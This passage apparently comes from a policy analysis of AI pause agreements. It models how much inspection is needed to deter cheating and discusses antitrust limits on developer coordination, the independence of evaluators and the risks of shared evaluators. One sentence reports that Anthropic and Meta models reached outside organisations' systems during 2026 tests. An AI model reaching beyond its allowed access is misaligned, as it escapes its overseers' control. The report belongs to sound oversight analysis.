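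A developer that advances secretly therefore gains 0.7 compared with keeping the agreement, while being caught lowers its payoff by 2.2. The inspection condition requires a detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

Inspectors have to find the breach while the other country can still respond. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. When inspectors find breaches at an average rate of m per month, the probability that they find one within w months is

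1 − e^(−mw).

With a 12-month window, they reach 32 percent if m is about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

In the model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. A country that cheats later therefore catches up faster, so inspections have to become more frequent to deter it. Gan assumes monitoring costs each country 27m.

| Month of the pause | Time for a cheating follower to catch up | Findings needed per month | Cost of monitoring to each country |
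|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 1.20 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 0.056 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 1.80 |

Each country gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so after 18.9 months it would no longer agree to pay for enough monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If the follower also had to match the leader's safety research, the agreement could last 25.5 months, because cooperation would be more valuable and cheating less tempting.

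These dates depend on invented payoffs, as Gan acknowledges, and it remains an equilibrium throughout for both countries to race. Gan also models catching up with the paused leader as a decisive gain. Yet in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats for an entire 36-month pause overtakes the leader only temporarily, and the leader restarts and still reaches the final level of capability first.

Monitoring that deters cheating may also do little to stop a country that cheats anyway. With a 32 percent chance of detection, 68 percent of secret advances would succeed. By Gan's formula, reducing the success rate to 10 percent would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what it gains from pausing. A country that doubts its rival's judgement would want much more monitoring than the deterrence condition requires.

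For companies, the window could be shorter. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. With the same payoffs, no voluntary agreement would hold even at the start. But two companies in the same country can sign a contract, and a court can order compensation after one has caught up. The window then matters less, unless the cheater gains a lead that no payment could offset. The companies would also need to know that a court would uphold their contract.

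### What competition law allows

A contract to slow AI development might be illegal in the US, where Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever their benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

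Felstead considers a coordinated pause a hard case, because a court could see it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives a similar warning about agreements to slow progress until safety research catches up. A company that slows down on its own doesn't have this problem, because it has made no agreement with a competitor. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI. Felstead suggests this promise could become an anticompetitive agreement once the two companies negotiated the help.

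Companies have more freedom to share technical warnings. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their statement covered technical details such as threat signatures and defences, not prices, output, costs or business plans. The table applies these distinctions to shared safety infrastructure, but only as a rough guide, because courts look at the details of each agreement.

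| What developers share or agree | Likely legal risk | How they could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about vulnerabilities and attacks | Low | Leave out commercial information |
| Joint tests and common methods | Moderate | Let each company decide alone what to release |
| Testing costs and plans for using compute | Higher | Report only to a neutral party |
| Pace of development or release dates | Highest | Ask the government to set the rule |

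A mechanism in which developers report their costs should therefore hide each developer's report from the others. An evaluator that tells developers whether everyone has kept to an agreed pace faces a more basic problem, since the agreement itself may be unlawful.

Felstead proposes several ways to make the law clearer. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts already judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason and limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, but Congress could allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, with outside review. Congress could also use the 2015 law that exempts the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust rules as a model.

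Regulators could act without Congress by replacing the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. According to the commentary *The “Safety” Cartel*, they opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February and stopped taking comments in May, but had not issued any guidelines when it was published. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for its view.

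Officials and companies disagree about whether safety work needs an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has suggested that existing law is flexible enough and invited developers to discuss their concerns. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said that his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. But three weeks later, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. The companies' statements are consistent if joint testing is mostly lawful already and a joint slowdown is not.

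Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg, reports that lawmakers have added the proposal to an annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would protect a shared incident database but not an agreement on pace.

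Under the White House accord, signatories are to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests that this could in practice serve as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. The accord may make federal officials less likely to bring a case, but it is not a law and probably gives little protection against private lawsuits. One plaintiff has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

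### When safety rules protect large developers

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson described requests for an antitrust exemption as "moat digging", meaning that large companies want barriers against challengers. *The “Safety” Cartel* explains that shared tests could create such barriers, because a company that helps decide which tests a model must pass before release also influences when its competitors can release theirs. Investments among AI companies add to the concern, since Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic.

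A large developer may support a useless test if it costs smaller competitors more. Suppose the test costs each of two established developers $10 million a year but deters a start-up from entering the market and taking $30 million of annual profit from each. Each gains $20 million a year, even if the test finds nothing. A designer therefore cannot treat large developers' support as evidence that a rule improves safety.

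Their support is not evidence against the rule either, because a useful test can have the same effect on a start-up. The designer has to consider what problems the test detects and whether a cheaper one would detect nearly as many. The designer could base fees on revenue and give smaller companies and developers of open models a say in the standards. Large developers might then object to paying for their competitors' tests, so the designer may need public money to keep them participating.

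### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer that chooses its own evaluator may prefer a lenient one. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of containing a serious fault. A strict evaluator would find the fault 80 percent of the time, and a lenient one 30 percent of the time. If finding the fault would delay release and cost the developer $50 million, the expected cost of delay is $20 million with the strict evaluator and $7.5 million with the lenient one, so the developer would pay up to $12.5 million more for the lenient one.

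With these numbers, the developer instead prefers the strict evaluator if a missed fault would cost the developer itself more than $50 million. Leniency is therefore most attractive when most of the damage would fall on outsiders, who have no part in choosing the evaluator.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer should not tie an evaluator's pay to its findings, and that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and control what they publish. They also suggest that evaluator staff who have not worked inside the developer should review the conclusions, because those who have may become too close to the people they work with.

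METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it less dependent on any single developer. It still needs developers to give it access. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the group acknowledged that companies had given it non-public access and compute credits for its research. An evaluator that accepts no fee can still hesitate to publish a harsh report if it might lose access to the next model as a result.

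A designer could collect a fee from every developer, pay evaluators from the pooled money and decide which developer each evaluator assesses. Evaluators would then gain nothing by pleasing the company they assess, although the designer would have to make sure they did careful work. This would be hard to arrange quickly, because few organisations have the necessary skills and most of them already work with the leading developers.

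Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, but either could make other employees more cautious. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help if employees trusted the interviews to stay private.

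### When one evaluator fails everyone

An evaluator that works for several developers may hold secrets from all of them, which makes it an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later searched its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

A shared evaluator can also repeat the same mistake at every company. Charnock and colleagues report that models from both Anthropic and Meta reached outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Companies that test separately can make similar mistakes, but a single mistake at a shared test facility can affect all of them at once.

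Suppose three developers' models have the same fault, and separate evaluators would each miss it 20 percent of the time, independently. All three would miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. A shared evaluator might be better and miss the fault only 10 percent of the time, but when it does, nobody finds the fault. If developers share incident reports, the three separate evaluators protect the group better, because one discovery is enough to warn everyone.

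Separate evaluators cost more, however. In the original example, the shared facility costs $50 million a year, and two high types would pay a combined $90 million to test alone. A second complete facility would bring the total to $100 million, which is $10 million more than testing alone. If an independent team repeated only the most important tests for $10 million, the developers would pay $60 million in total and keep three quarters of their saving. The second team would need its own methods and systems, or it might make the same mistakes as the first.
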